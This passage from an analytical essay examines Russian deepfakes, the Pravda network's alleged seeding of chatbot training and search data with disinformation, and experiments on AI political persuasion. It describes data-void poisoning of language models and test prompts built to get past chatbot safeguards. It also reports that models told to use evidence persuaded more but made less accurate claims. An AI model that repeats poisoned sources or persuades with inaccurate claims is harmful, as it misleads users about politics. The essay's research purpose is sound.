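More recent Russian figures show that deepfakes have become common. TASS's *Russia reports record-high proliferation of deep fake videos* (2025) gives a count by Dialogue Regions, a Russian organisation that the US Treasury sanctioned in 2024 over influence operations. It found 342 different deepfakes on the Russian internet in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 84 in all of 2024. Regional governors and other officials were the subject of 79% of them, and the governor of Belgorod, on the Ukrainian border, appeared in 15. Dialogue Regions counted 122.5 million views across some 55,000 copies, or about 2,200 views a copy. It did not say who made the videos,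 and Ukrainian services, criminals and pranksters would all have reasons to imitate a governor.

### Russian operations

Russia's supporters had already tried a similar trick on Ukraine. On March 16, 2022, hackers took over the news ticker of the channel Ukraine 24 and displayed a fake message from President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to give up their weapons. A deepfake video with a similar message appeared the same day. Zelensky quickly denied it and Ukrainians mocked its poor picture and sound, according to the *Russian War Report* by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Both the Zelensky and Putin fakes depended on breaking into a broadcaster or website, so they combined the technical and psychological branches of information confrontation.

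Later Russian fakes were better. DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024) describes three videos from November 2023 in which General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, seemed to accuse Zelensky of killing the general's aide. In another case, someone posing as former president Petro Poroshenko on a video call got foreign volunteers in Ukraine's army to agree with inflammatory remarks about Zelensky. The caller could blame a bad connection for the flaws in the picture.

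After the attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall in March 2024, the Russian channel NTV, which belongs to the state-controlled company Gazprom, aired a clip in which a Ukrainian security official, Oleksii Danilov, appeared to gloat about it. The clip combined two old interviews with an AI-generated voice. In this case a national broadcaster showed a deepfake to its own Russian audience, whereas the hackers behind the Putin address had to break in to get theirs on air.

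DFRLab concluded that, up to April 2024, AI had not outperformed older methods such as showing real footage with a false explanation. Video generators have improved a great deal since then, so that may no longer be true of quality, but putting a new caption on an old clip is still cheaper.

Russia has also been accused of trying to influence chatbots. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, describe a network of websites called Pravda that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard believes the articles are meant to be read by machines. A chatbot can absorb them in training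 or find them when it searches the web for an answer.

NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on the network's false claims. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that 33.5% of answers repeated the claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% were inconclusive. The network published 3.6 million articles, but nobody outside the AI companies knows how many of them the chatbots have used. NewsGuard therefore went too far when it wrote that the 3.6 million articles were now part of Western systems' output.

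In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) report a much lower result. Working from Manchester and Bern, they put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeated each one, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers, nearly always when the question concerned an obscure story that reliable media had not covered. The researchers blame these gaps in coverage, which they call data voids, and see little sign of successful manipulation. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for using ones designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards.

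The two explanations are compatible, because a propagandist who publishes thousands of articles on subjects nobody else covers is deliberately filling a data void. Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids may be artificial. Their results are better evidence that ordinary users will seldom encounter these claims than that Moscow isn't trying to spread them.

### Does AI persuade people?

In experiments, conversational AI does change people's political views. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with one of 19 language models instructed to argue a particular side, and rated it again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

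A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinion by 11.8 points on average, and GPT-4.5 by 10.5. The points measure movement along the scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Telling models to use facts and evidence made them more persuasive but less accurate. With that instruction, the share of GPT-4o's claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Personal information about the participant added less than half a point, which fits the Oxford result that Fedorchenko cites.

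Persuasion doesn't require an expensive model either. The researchers had a small, freely available model write at least 12 versions of each reply, and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching an older version of GPT-4o. Russia could therefore run persuasive chatbots even if its AI industry is behind.

More recently, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who argue professionally or competitively. AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had helped to choose the topics and researched them in advance. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had extra coaching. The advantage seems to come from how much information AI can supply.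 The effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people questioned again five to ten months later.

A covert campaign would find these results hard to reproduce, mainly because it has to get people's attention first. The participants were paid volunteers, and in the 2026 study a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Suppose a million people see a post and one in a thousand starts a conversation of that kind. If those 1,000 people move by 13 points, the average shift across the million is 0.013 points, and after some months it is about 0.002. (The response rate is invented, but the *Unheard Voice* accounts might have envied it.)

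The participants were also British and mostly discussed British policy. Russians contacted by a stranger about the war may have firmer opinions, and they can be prosecuted for what they write in reply. They see state television every day, while the experiments tested one or a few conversations. The effect on them could be much smaller.

A company with a popular chatbot doesn't have this problem, because its users start the conversations themselves. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. In their 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, though they did not observe a company doing so. That possibility is closer to the Russian case for sovereign AI than any of the bot networks are.
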